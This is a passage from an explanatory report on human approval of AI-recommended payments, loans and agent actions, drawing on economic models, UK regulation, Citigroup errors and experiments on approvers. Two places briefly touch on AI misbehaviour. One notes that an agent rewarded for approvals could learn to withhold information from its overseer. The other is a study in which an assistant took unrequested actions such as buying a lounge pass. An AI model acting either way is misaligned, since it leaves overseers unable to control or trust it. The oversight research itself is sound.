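Under the routing rule, the £300,000 payment and the £18m provision go to a senior approver or a committee. Evidence only shows how likely a recommendation is to be right, and someone also has to decide whether the company should bear the remaining risk. The person who knows the supplier or the loans best is often too close to the proposal to make that decision well, even if the company asks them for more evidence.

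### What a higher level adds

In the earlier example, a payment to newly changed bank details still had a 1.3% chance of being wrong after a phone call to the supplier. Losing £300,000 would use up 15% of a department's £2m annual budget, but only 0.15% of the company's £200m annual spending. The finance director can treat the payment as one of many risks that average out, and so apply the release threshold, which counts every pound equally. The department head can't, because one such loss would mean cancelling other work. A higher level may therefore approve a payment that a lower level would be right to refuse.

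Senior people can also see what separate loans add up to. Suppose AI systems at three branches of a bank each recommend a £4m loan, and each loan is within the branch manager's limit. All three borrowers belong to one family, and the bank doesn't want to lend that family more than £10m. Each evidence file could be flawless, but only someone who sees all three will notice that the bank is about to lend the family £12m.

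Whether the approver shares the proposer's financial incentive also matters. A loan officer whose bonus is 0.5% of each loan earns £20,000 from a £4m loan this year, and may have left by the time it defaults. Passing the decision to someone more senior doesn't always remove the incentive. The branch manager often has the same sales target, and a chief executive whose bonus depends on profit has more to gain from a low provision than the analyst who prepared it.

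Some decisions bind the whole organisation, and only certain people may make them. Under UK company law, the board must approve the annual accounts and a director must sign them, even when the evidence for the figures is strong.

### Formal and real authority

Senior people usually know less about a proposal than whoever prepared it, and have less time to examine it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a subordinate looks for a good project and recommends one, and a superior can overrule the recommendation. A superior who has learned enough picks the project that is best for the organisation. One who has learned nothing approves the recommendation, because choosing blindly would probably be worse. The subordinate, which may now be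 an AI system, then has real authority without formal authority.

Before the cost of the superior's time, the organisation gains on average

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

Here B is the gain from the best project, E is the chance that the superior becomes informed, and e is the chance that the subordinate does. The subordinate's favourite project earns a share α of B on average.

Suppose an AI system recommends where a company should invest its spare cash, and the treasurer approves each investment. The best choice earns £1m, and anything else earns nothing. The system has enough information to make a recommendation 95% of the time (e), and its recommendation is the best choice 80% of the time (α). When the treasurer has time to form an independent view, they find the best choice. Otherwise they approve whatever the system recommends. If they have time for 60% of decisions, the company earns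 £904,000 per decision on average, and the system in effect decides 38% of cases. If other work cuts the treasurer's share to 10%, the average falls to £784,000 and the system decides about 86% of cases, even though the treasurer has the same title and approval limit.

Urgency has a similar effect, since superiors investigate less when they have less time. Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who get involved only once the annual report is finished usually have to rubber-stamp it. A board that wants a real say over the £18m provision should discuss the 2% default rate weeks before the accounts are due.

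Approving proposals without checking them makes sense only if they are good enough. At 99.5% accuracy, the irrecoverable million-dollar payment doesn't meet that standard, so an approver who can't check it should refuse. Aghion and Tirole show in a footnote that even an uninformed superior can use formal authority to get information, by withholding approval until the subordinate has ruled out the harmful options. For example, an approver who can't judge a payment can withhold approval until someone phones the supplier.

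In the model, an organisation does best to overload its superiors, because subordinates who expect interference put less effort into finding good projects. An AI agent doesn't get discouraged, so a company gets no such benefit from overloading the agent's approver. But the model also implies that subordinates may withhold information that would help a superior overrule them. Developers who reward an agent for getting its proposals approved could train it to do the same, which is a good reason to have separate software assemble the evidence file.

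The model also links authority to reversibility. Under what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, the subordinate acts without prior approval and the superior can stop the project later, at a cost. The superior steps in only when the mistake costs more than the reversal. If reversing a payment costs £2,000 in fees and staff time, a manager should let a £500 mistake stand. If nobody can reverse the payment, the right to overrule it afterwards is worthless, so the manager has to use that right before release.

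Aghion and Tirole predict that superiors will keep the decisions that matter most to them and the ones they know best. These criteria can conflict. A finance director cares a great deal about the provision but may know little about default models. The bank can split the decision so that a specialist confirms the loan data and says which default rates are reasonable, and the finance director or a committee chooses a figure within that range and is accountable for it.

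### Approvals in series

A company worried that one approver will miss an error can require two. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) examines how an organisation's structure combines its members' mistakes in rejecting good projects and accepting bad ones. Suppose each approver independently passes 95% of good proposals and 40% of bad ones. If a proposal needs both approvals, about 90% of good proposals (0.95 × 0.95) and 16% of bad ones (0.4 × 0.4) get through.

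The second approver also turns away good proposals. If five of 1,000 proposals are bad, the first approver stops three of them, along with about 50 good proposals. The second stops, on average, 1.2 more bad proposals and 47 more good ones. Whether the second review is worthwhile depends on how much a bad proposal costs. The table uses the earlier example of a million-dollar payment, in which a correct payment earns a $2,000 discount, each review costs $50 and refusing a payment loses only the discount.

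| Approvers in series | Good passed | Bad passed | Average gain, nothing recoverable | Average gain, 99% recoverable, $500 to undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | −$3,010 | $1,938 |
| 1 | 95% | 40% | −$160 | $1,820 |
| 2 | 90% | 16% | $899 | $1,690 |
| 3 | 86% | 6% | $1,244 | $1,561 |
| 4 | 81% | 3% | $1,308 | $1,435 |

The company gains most by requiring four approvers for the irrecoverable payment (a fifth would lower the gain to $1,263) and none for the recoverable one. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) proves more generally that the best number of approval levels falls when proposals are better or reviews cost more, and rises when bad proposals do more damage. It also notes that chains of approval cause the longest delays. If each extra approver took a day and cost the company $300 of the discount, three would be better than four.

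This assumes that the approvers make independent mistakes. Suppose instead that 30% of the bad payments rest on forgeries that fool everyone who reads the file, and that each approver misses one in seven of the others. Each approver still passes 40% of bad payments, but two in series now pass 31% instead of 16%. The average gain on the irrecoverable payment falls from $899 to $127. The second approver might also read less carefully after seeing the first signature. Giving each approver different evidence helps, as it does with a second AI model. One could phone the supplier while the other checks with the warehouse that the goods arrived.

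A committee whose members must all agree accepts the same proposals as a chain with the same number of people. It decides faster but takes more work, because every member reads every proposal, including those the first person in a chain would have rejected. A committee can also decide by majority. If two of three members must agree, 99% of good proposals and 35% of bad ones pass, and both figures are better than a single approver's. For the irrecoverable payment, requiring all three to agree is still much better, because each bad payment that gets through costs so much.

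Sah and Stiglitz call an organisation a polyarchy if any one person's approval is enough. A company can create one by accident if it lets a proposer take a refused proposal to someone else. With two approvers to try, 64% of bad proposals get through. An agent can resubmit in seconds, so the software should return any resubmission to the person who refused the original, or to someone more senior who can see the reasons for the refusal.

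### Who is fit to approve

Extra signatures achieve little if the people signing can't do the job. An approver needs competence, independence from the proposer, the relevant information, enough time, and the power to refuse without being penalized.

The knowledge a reviewer needs depends on what the approval is for. Writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim advise organisations to define the goal before choosing the person. A reviewer checking accuracy has to know the subject, while one checking legal compliance has to know the rules. An approver must also have the authority to override the tool, which Dinstein and Kim distinguish from a role limited to observing and reporting.

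The last condition is the easiest to overlook. A manager may have the authority to refuse a loan to the bank's largest customer but still expect to miss a promotion for doing so. A company can check its records to see whether people who refuse proposals get worse appraisals or are often overruled by their bosses.

The table applies these conditions to five levels of approval.

| Level | Suitable for | Competence and information | Independence | Time | Freedom to refuse |
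|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic release | £600 repair invoice; £40 refund within a daily cap | Only what the records contain | Good, if someone outside the agent's team writes the rules | Under a second | Can block without fear, but only for reasons in its rules |
| Line manager | £20,000 payment to a regular supplier | Knows the supplier and the work | Weak, because the manager often wants the goods | A few minutes | Can refuse, but delays the team's own work |
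| Independent specialist | £300,000 payment after bank details change | Knows fraud or credit, but perhaps not the supplier | Good, if the proposing team has no say over the specialist's pay | Up to a few hours | Good, if only a more senior specialist can overrule |
| Committee | £18m provision | Several kinds of expertise, but relies on a paper that others prepared | Mixed | Perhaps half an hour, plus reading | Can refuse, but finds it hard close to a deadline |
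| Board | Annual accounts, a takeover, overall limits for AI agents | Sees the whole company but knows least about each case | Outside directors are independent, but managers control what they see | Often minutes per item | Has the final say, though refusing may alarm investors |

No level meets every condition. The line manager knows the most about the payment but is the least independent, while the board is nearly the reverse. A company can often meet the missing condition more easily than it can move the decision to another level. If a committee lacks time, for instance, the company can send it fewer items.

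Committees can also discourage investigation, a weakness not listed in the table. In one version of Aghion and Tirole's model, several equal partners share the gain from a project, and each has less reason to investigate because the others might. Under some assumptions about the effort investigation requires, the group learns less than a single owner would. A bank can reduce this problem by making one named member responsible for challenging the default rate and another for challenging the loss on each default.

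### Named managers and the three lines of defence

UK financial firms also have to decide which executive answers for an AI agent. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026) explains that the Senior Managers Regime makes named individuals responsible for regulated activities and requires them to take reasonable steps to prevent breaches. The regime has applied to banks since 2016 and to most other financial firms since 2019. Regulators can fine the responsible manager for a firm's breach, or ban them from the industry, but have to show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps, so an expensive mistake by an agent doesn't automatically make its manager liable.

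The executive held responsible under the regime usually doesn't approve individual payments. In 2018, a failed move to a new computer system left many TSB customers unable to use their accounts. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises UK banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that the bank managed its outsourcing properly. A manager who accepts an AI supplier's assurances without checking them could face a similar case.

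According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, UK rules don't prescribe a senior manager responsibility for AI, so firms have to choose which senior manager is responsible. It usually makes sense to choose the head of the business unit that uses the agent, because that person decides how much the agent may do and benefits when it does more. If a bank chooses its head of technology, that person will answer for lending decisions they have no power over.

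It is also unclear what counts as reasonable steps. *AI agents and the SMCR* (2026), by Aveni, which sells compliance software, reports that an FCA official told Parliament's Treasury Committee that individuals are "on the hook" for harm to consumers through AI. In January 2026 the committee asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year how much assurance it expects from senior managers. The FCA has since published findings on good practice, but a lawyer quoted in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) said in November that they did little to clarify its expectations. Later that month the FCA issued a statement on AI agents, and Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that the regulator reminded firms that regulatory obligations stay with them and their senior managers.

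In a speech that Aveni quotes, Sheldon Mills asked what reasonable steps look like when a model updates weekly or contains parts the manager doesn't directly control. PA Consulting's *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far* suggests that the executive should understand the system's purpose, limits, main drivers and warning signs well enough to challenge its use and to act when it goes wrong. That seems a fair minimum, and for a payments agent it would include knowing its caps, who can stop it and when the supplier last changed the model.

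According to Aveni's summary of the Mills Review, the regime works well while people operate, collaborate with or consult AI systems. It comes under pressure when people become approvers, because firms then struggle to show that they have meaningful control. A signature on each payment is therefore weak proof of reasonable steps. A record of what the approver saw, how long they had to decide and how often they refused would be more convincing.

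Many banks divide responsibility for risk into three lines of defence. The first line is the business that makes loans or payments, and it owns the risks it takes. The second is the risk and compliance staff, who set limits and challenge the business. The third is the internal auditors, who check the work of the other two and report to the board.

Release authority mostly belongs with the business, since the people who take a risk should answer for it. The bank can also require a risk officer's agreement for large or unusual cases. But if risk officers approve every routine payment, they become part of the process they should be challenging. Auditors shouldn't approve payments at all, because they would later have to audit their own decisions. AI could weaken this arrangement if the business, the risk team and the auditors all use the same model and so share its mistakes.

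### An AI reviewer with only a veto

Software can approve small payments within limits that people have set. Whether an AI system should have any authority over larger payments depends on the kind of authority. *An Emerging Retail Portfolio Management Application* (Pishehvar, 2026) describes a system for private investors in which one AI model recommends trades and a separate language model reviews them. The reviewer can change a recommended purchase or sale to "hold" or attach a warning. It can't propose a trade, turn a sale into a purchase or loosen a limit. The investor has to confirm every trade, and another check limits each order to $5,000 by default.

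The reviewer chooses which shares to look into and can search news, earnings dates and recent prices. Under fixed rules, the system then stops a trade if the company reports earnings within two trading days, or if the share price has moved by at least 10% in ten days. A move of 6–10% produces a warning. Ordinary code recalculates the result from the price data and overrides the language model if the model picked the wrong category.

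An AI reviewer that can stop a trade but can't let one take effect has no release authority. A veto is a fairly safe power to give an AI system, since a person can usually reverse a wrong refusal. It can also stop many bad proposals while blocking few good ones. Suppose a human approver normally passes 95% of good proposals and 40% of bad ones. Adding an AI reviewer that passes 98% of good proposals and half of bad ones would lower those rates to 93% and 20%, if their mistakes are independent and the person stays equally careful.

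Stopping a trade can also do harm. One of Pishehvar's example users needs to sell shares next month to pay the deposit on a home. If the price fell 10% in ten days, the rule would block the sale, and the price might keep falling. The investor needs a way to override the veto or to sell directly through the broker.

If the reviewer breaks down, there is no veto and the recommendation goes to the investor unchanged. Pishehvar calls this "fail-safe" because a breakdown can't add a trade or enlarge one. That is tolerable when the investor confirms each order and the limit is $5,000. It would be a mistake for a £300,000 payment, because the company relied on the extra check when it decided how much other review the payment needed. The system should hold that payment if the reviewer breaks down. The application has no real customers yet, and Pishehvar's tests measure investment returns, not whether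 the reviewer stops the right trades. A planned pilot would record how often the reviewer intervenes and whether users agree.

An AI system is a poor candidate for the authority to approve large payments. It can't bear a loss or answer to a regulator, and it can bind the bank only through authority that people gave it. It earns no bonus and may track the bank's total exposure better than any person can. The bank can use that tracking without giving the system release authority, by having it report the total exposure to the person who decides.

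### Absence and withdrawal

When an approver goes on holiday, companies that haven't planned for it tend to improvise, often by sharing a password. An assistant's approval of a payment is then logged under the finance director's name. It is better for the finance director's superior to name a deputy in advance, with a start date, an end date and a limit. The deputy must meet the same conditions as the approver, which rules out the person who prepared the proposal and anyone who reports to them. If nobody suitable is available, the request should go up a level.

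A member's absence also changes a committee's error rates. A committee that needs two votes out of three passes 35% of bad proposals. If one member is away and the other two must both agree, it passes 16% but rejects more good ones. If the chair instead accepts a single vote, the committee passes 64% of bad proposals. A committee should therefore decide in advance how many votes it will require when a member is absent.

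Companies need to be able to withdraw authority quickly, from people and from systems. A person may change jobs or turn out to own shares in a supplier. An agent may breach its cap, or its vendor may update the model. Cao (2026), in *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*, says a bank should establish, among other things, who can intervene before it delegates anything. It often makes sense to move an agent down one level instead of switching it off. An agent that was paying invoices alone can go back to proposing payments while someone investigates, so the company can keep paying its suppliers.

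A single bad outcome is weak grounds for withdrawing a person's authority. An approver who misses 40% of bad payments, the rate used above, has about a one-in-three chance of missing at least three out of five. If a company removes approvers after one visible mistake, the others will learn to refuse anything doubtful, and the company won't easily see the harm those refusals do.

### Blame without control

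Critics of human approval suspect that the approver is there mainly to take the blame. Suppose a clerk has to approve 400 AI-generated payments in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each. If one of them goes to a fraudster, the company reports a human error, and the log shows the clerk's name but not that of the executive who decided that one person could check 400 payments.

Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* quotes the review's statement that firms and individuals stay accountable even for parts of a model's behaviour they can't directly control. There is a good case for holding the firm accountable, because it chose to use the model and could have chosen a safer use for it. The case is weaker for an employee who had no say in that choice.

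Aghion and Tirole discuss legal writing that proposes matching liability to real authority. On that view, directors or parent companies should be more liable if they oversee few activities, because they can control each one more closely. By the same reasoning, someone who decides 20 large loans a month should answer for each decision. A clerk who handles 400 payments a day should answer for following the procedure, and whoever set that workload should answer for errors that nobody could catch at that speed.

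Blame can also make approvals worse. An approver who could lose their job over a wrong payment, and gains nothing from a right one, will want to be close to 100% certain before releasing it. They will refuse too many payments, or ask for more paperwork until someone else shares the responsibility. If refusals also annoy their boss, they may approve everything instead.

Naming a responsible person gives that person a reason to examine the recommendation and gives customers someone to appeal to. But the approver is a scapegoat if they lacked the time, information or power to do anything except sign. Companies can guard against this by letting approvers return a request as "unable to judge", without counting it as a refusal or a failure. The payment then stays on hold, and the manager who designed the process has to explain why nobody could judge the request.

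## How well human approvers catch errors

Approvers with enough time, information and power to refuse can still approve a payment they should have stopped. The earlier calculations assumed that a reviewer catches 60% of wrong payments, and much of the case for human approval depends on whether that figure is realistic. Two mistakes at Citigroup, neither involving AI advice, show that people can overlook even enormous errors. Experiments give a better idea of how often they miss ordinary ones.

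### Two errors at Citigroup

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million and entered one worth $444 billion. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the order system produced 711 alerts in a single pop-up window, which showed 18 lines at a time. Of these, 65 were hard blocks, which a trader can't override. The rest were soft blocks, and the trader overrode them without having to scroll through the list. Reading all 711 alerts at two seconds each would have taken about 24 minutes.

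According to the FCA, the hard blocks stopped $255 billion of the order and the remaining $189 billion went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares while several European share indices briefly fell. Two monitoring teams could have raised the alarm. One team's system filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The other team was on leave, and the colleagues covering for it didn't react to 284 alerts about oversized orders. The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order after about 15 minutes. In May 2024 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the firm £33.9 million and the FCA fined it £27.8 million.

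A hard block on the total value of a basket would have stopped the whole order. Citigroup's New York desk had one, but the London desk didn't. London's hard limit for a single stock within a basket was $2 billion, about 34 times the value of the entire basket the trader wanted to sell. The firm later cut that limit to $250 million.

In April 2024 Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in ‘near miss’* (Gandel and Franklin, 2025) reports that sanctions screening had held up four small payments to an account in Brazil, which stayed stuck after the bank cleared them. An employee had to enter them by hand on a rarely used back-up screen, where the amount field already contained 15 zeros. The employee didn't delete the zeros, and a second official assigned to check the transaction missed them. A third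 employee caught the error 90 minutes after the bank posted it, because the bank's account balances looked wrong.

Citigroup reversed the $81 trillion entry several hours later, and no money left the bank. *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025) quotes the bank's statement that it could not have executed a payment of that size. The third employee, who caught the error, may have been no more careful than the two who missed it, but was looking at different information that made the error obvious.

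Neither case shows how often approvers miss errors, since reporters and regulators rarely describe the errors that approvers catch. Gandel and Franklin report that Citigroup had ten near misses of $1 billion or more that year, but banks don't have to report near misses to regulators, so there is no complete record to compare that number with.

### What professionals do with AI advice

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 older experiments. On average, a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, especially on tasks that involved making a decision. People mostly improved results where they were already better than the AI. The AI systems in those experiments are now several generations old, and newer studies of people who lend, hire or invest for a living show more about when a person helps.

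*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a 2023 experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on whether human oversight prevents discrimination. The researchers asked 1,411 banking and personnel professionals in Germany and Italy to choose one loan or job applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third decided alone. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

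The professionals followed both systems to the same degree. Those who decided alone favoured women, while those with the generic AI favoured men, despite the warning. But they didn't follow either system closely. Even when an AI graded one applicant two points higher overall, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine's advice. They did not find automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

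The equal treatment of the two systems is more worrying for an approval process than the aversion, because approvers add protection only if they accept sound recommendations more often than unsound ones. However, the professionals earned only about €5 each and might take more care with real loans.

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found a better result in recruiting. On its measure of gender fairness, where higher is fairer, the AI's recommendations scored at most 0.699 on their own. The candidates recruiters picked from those recommendations scored 0.791, and those they found by searching without AI scored 0.813. Recruiters who reviewed the AI's list and then searched for themselves produced the fairest selection. This suggests reviewers do better when they can look beyond the options the AI gives them.

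Loan officers who overrule an AI have a mixed record. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examines a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. Its AI recommended whether to lend and on what terms, and an officer made the final decision after an online meeting with the applicant. On loans approved in 2024, the officers' decisions earned less on average than the AI's recommendations would have, by about 0.5% of the amount lent, although they did better in 52% of cases. Officers added more value when they used information the AI lacked, such as the applicant's explanation of a lawsuit. They added less when they had personal ties to the borrower, were behind on their targets or faced a complex application.

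The AI had recommended refusing 61% of these loans. The company had brought officers back because its AI was refusing too many applicants, so it may have been willing to accept a lower profit per loan. The study covers only approved loans, so it can't show how many good applicants the officers turned away.

Overrides worked better in the loan experiment in *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025). In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu says that the algorithm was already highly accurate, and that the gains came from a fairly small number of cases in which loan evaluators corrected its mistakes. Too much disagreement made decisions worse. Evaluators who could see the main factors behind a recommendation were better at choosing when to disagree, particularly when those factors seemed to contradict each other, though they didn't disagree much more often. They rejected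 fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones.

A simpler display can also improve decisions. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, asked 150 loan specialists to approve the applicants they expected to repay. Specialists who saw only whether the AI's score was above or below 50% were 4 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the exact score, and 6 points more accurate than those without AI. But the specialists had no useful information that the AI lacked, so the simpler display probably helped by getting them to follow the AI more consistently. It could also make the AI's mistakes harder to catch, because it removes detail that an approver might question.

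*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment at a large European savings bank. Giving a banker the final say over AI investment advice didn't lower its quality, and customers followed it more than advice from an AI alone. An error the banker misses could therefore do more damage than the same error in AI-only advice.

### Approving an agent's actions

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested approval of an agent's actions more directly. In it, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11 of these actions. The other seven went beyond the tasks, such as reading recent bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

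One group approved or refused each action. Another group saw only the ten actions an AI model had picked out, which included all seven unrequested ones. The remaining participants set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

| | Approve every action | AI picks what to ask about | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
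| Total time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Unrequested actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

People who saw every action approved 94% of the required actions and 40% of the unrequested ones. These rates almost exactly match those assumed earlier for approvers in series, but the match is partly luck because results varied widely between actions. This group stopped 79% of attempts to post publicly that the user was travelling, but only 12% of calls to the airport to confirm a flight. Many people would welcome that call, so approving it may not be a mistake. Someone checking payments has a clearer standard, but is looking for much rarer errors. Perhaps one payment in 200 is wrong, whereas seven of the 18 actions in the experiment were unrequested.

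Fewer requests did not lead to better decisions. People who saw only the requests the AI selected spent 12 seconds on each instead of eight, but blocked slightly fewer unrequested actions. People who set rules did worst. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

Part of the reason may be that cautious people had chosen "never" and so didn't see those requests. That can't explain all of it, because 31 of the 35 people in this group chose "ask" for spending. Of those 31, 61% approved the lounge pass, compared with 32% of the people who saw every action. Yan also recruited some of this group later, so the comparison isn't fully random. Participants reported a high level of control under all three designs, which suggests that a company can't test an approval process by asking approvers whether they feel in control.

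### Why approvers miss errors

Some approvers have too much to read. The software professionals interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) monitored agents more or less closely depending on how much time they had, how tired they were, how risky the task felt and how far they trusted the agent. Chen and colleagues found that loan officers added less value at the busiest times of day and in the half-hour before dinner, but the effect was small. Complex applications, including those from industries the officer didn't know, reduced the value officers added by roughly two to six times as much.

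Errors are also harder to spot when they are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searching cluttered pictures for a tool missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. A manager who approves ten payments a week, of which 0.5% are wrong, will get a wrong one about every 20 weeks. If the manager misses it, the company may not find out for months, so the manager has little chance to learn from the mistake.

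A more accurate AI gives reviewers less reason to check carefully, because they find errors less often. At an error rate of 0.5%, a reviewer who spends five minutes on each payment comes across a wrong one every 17 hours on average. At 0.05%, that becomes 167 hours. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* argues from a formal model that people may put in so little effort with a very good AI that the combined result is worse than with a weaker one. Suppose an upgrade halves the AI's error rate from 0.5% to 0.25%, but reviewers relax and catch only 10% of errors instead of 60%. The share of payments that are wrong and get through then rises from 0.2% to 0.225%.

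Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, affects experts too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. An approver who sees a 2% default rate is likely to ask whether 2% is acceptable, though it would be more useful to ask what the rate should be.

Long, fluent reports can make the problem worse by giving people more to weigh. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2025) studied financial analysts after the data company FactSet added generative AI to its product in 2023. Reports linked to FactSet used 26% more distinct sources and 21% more analytical methods, but relative forecast accuracy fell when analysts had more information to process. It did not fall for a machine-learning model using the same information, which suggests that the analysts struggled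 to use what the AI had found.

Managers without that expertise may be easier to mislead. In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025), nearly 300 managers and executives forecast Nvidia's share price. Those who consulted ChatGPT became more overconfident and less accurate, while those who talked to colleagues became more cautious and improved their forecasts.

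More detail can also help. *1 + 1 > 2?*, by Lu and Zhang, reports a field experiment at a large Asian microloan company in which evaluators made significantly better loan decisions when they had both a large amount of information and the machine's explanations. Together with the experiment by Wang and colleagues, this suggests that explanations help people who can compare them with the facts of the case, which a payments clerk who sees only the agent's summary can't do.

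### When two approvers make the same mistake

Two approvers can make the same mistake, even though companies often add the second to catch what the first misses. If they look at the same screen, they see the same misleading figure, and they may have learned the same wrong idea of how the software works. All three people who approved Citibank's Revlon payment misunderstood the software in the same way.

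Suppose each approver misses 40% of wrong payments. Write m for that share and ρ for the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both approvers always miss the same payments. The share of wrong payments that gets past both is

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

The table assumes that 0.5% of payments are wrong and that the second approver reads every payment, which costs $50 per payment. It leaves out the cost of refusing correct payments.

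| Correlation (ρ) | Wrong payments that both miss | Extra errors caught by the second approver, per 100 wrong payments | Effective loss at which the second review breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 24 | $42,000 |
| 0.5 | 28% | 12 | $83,000 |
| 0.75 | 34% | 6 | $167,000 |
| 0.9 | 38% | 2 | $417,000 |
| 1 | 40% | 0 | Never |

At a correlation of 0.75, the second approver catches a quarter as many extra errors as an independent one would. A company that assumed the two approvers were independent would expect 16% of wrong payments to get through, but 34% would.

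A weaker check can be more useful than a stronger one if it relies on different information. Suppose the first approver misses 40% of wrong payments. If an independent check of account balances catches only 30% of those, 28% of wrong payments still get through. That is better than adding a second approver who catches 60% but makes mostly the same mistakes as the first. In the extreme case of the $81 trillion credit, two people missed the error on the entry itself, but it showed up in the account balances.

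### Testing the approvers

A person can click "approve" without checking the proposal. Hsu and colleagues would classify an agent as needing human approval for every material action only if the approval log shows that reviewers take time, sometimes edit proposals and sometimes refuse them. If reviewers approve by reflex, the bank would have to treat the agent as one that handles the whole task itself and asks for help only when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard, regardless of how the software is configured.

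Suggested evidence of real approval includes the time reviewers take, their edit and refusal rates, a quality check on a sample of reviews, and whether the screen shows what the action will affect. Another suggestion is to plant materially wrong proposals among the real ones and count how many reviewers catch. The software blocks the planted ones before they can take effect.

The planted proposals are the most valuable part because the other measures are easy to misread. For example, a high approval rate doesn't prove that an approver is inattentive. If 0.5% of proposals are wrong, a perfect approver approves 99.5% of all proposals, one who catches 60% of the errors approves 99.7%, and one who never reads them approves 100%. Over a few hundred reviews, chance could hide those differences.

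Frequent disagreement doesn't prove good judgement either, as the Chinese loan officers showed. If a company requires approvers to refuse 2% of proposals, they can meet the target by refusing correct ones. Review time is also an unreliable measure of care, because an experienced clerk may need only ten seconds for a familiar invoice, and an approver may leave a request open for an hour while at lunch.

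A company can estimate an approver's catch rate directly by planting errors, but it needs a fair number of them. If an approver catches 30 out of 50, the estimate is 60%, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 72%. Gathering the same evidence from real errors would take much longer, since it would take about 10,000 payments to produce 50 of them, and the company would also have to discover the ones that everyone missed.

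A company can use the same test to estimate how independent two approvers are. Suppose it sends the same 50 planted errors to each approver separately, and each misses 20. If their misses were independent, they would have about eight in common. If they have 16 in common, the correlation between their misses is about 0.67, and the company should give one of them different information or a different task.

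Approvers who are tested with planted errors may learn to recognise them, especially if the planted proposals all use the same fake supplier. Planting also makes errors more common, which may keep approvers alert but raises the measured catch rate above what it would be without the test. The results apply only to the kinds of error the company thought to plant, so approvers who catch every duplicate invoice may still miss a forged one.

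### What could improve approval

Catching some errors shouldn't depend on anyone's attention. A limit on the total value of an order would have protected Citigroup better than 711 warnings did, and the software could have listed the few most serious warnings first. After an earlier trading loss of $2.7 million in 2018, Citigroup had concluded in a review that one of its monitoring systems needed to rank alerts by size.

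Reducing the number of reviews saves time but may not make each one better. In Yan's experiment, letting an AI choose which actions to show saved 22 seconds per person but let through about 0.4 more unrequested actions. The saving could be far larger for payments, because nearly all of them are correct. Suppose software selects a tenth of payments for review, and these include 90% of the wrong ones. If reviewers still catch 60% of the errors they see, they catch 54% of all errors with a tenth of the reviews. If the extra time raises their catch rate to 70%, they catch 63% of all errors, slightly more than the 60% they would catch by reviewing everything. The company should test whether the catch rate rises before it relies on the change.

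Forming a view before seeing the AI's answer is a promising way to reduce anchoring. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) used this procedure in a loan experiment, where participants judged each application on their own, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answers. A bank that records both answers can see when the AI's advice changed a decision and, once the loan is repaid or defaults, whether the change was an improvement. For payments, the checker could type the amount from the original instruction before seeing the first person's entry. At Citigroup, a checker who did this would probably have typed $280.

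This takes longer, so it makes most sense for large payments and for judgements about figures such as the default rate. Approvers may also stick to their first answer and reject good advice.

Rotating approvers could reduce fatigue and stop them from getting too close to particular borrowers or suppliers, but none of these experiments tested rotation directly. The results from Chen and colleagues suggest that rotation could help with personal ties but do harm if it moves officers into industries they don't know. A bank could rotate officers among borrowers in the same industry and avoid scheduling difficult cases at the end of a long shift.

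Changing how a company evaluates its approvers can help too. In July 2024 the Chinese lender began explicitly counting the default rate of approved loans in officers' evaluations. Officers then made better use of information the AI lacked, and personal ties did less harm. But complexity and fatigue did more harm, perhaps because the officers now had more to think about.

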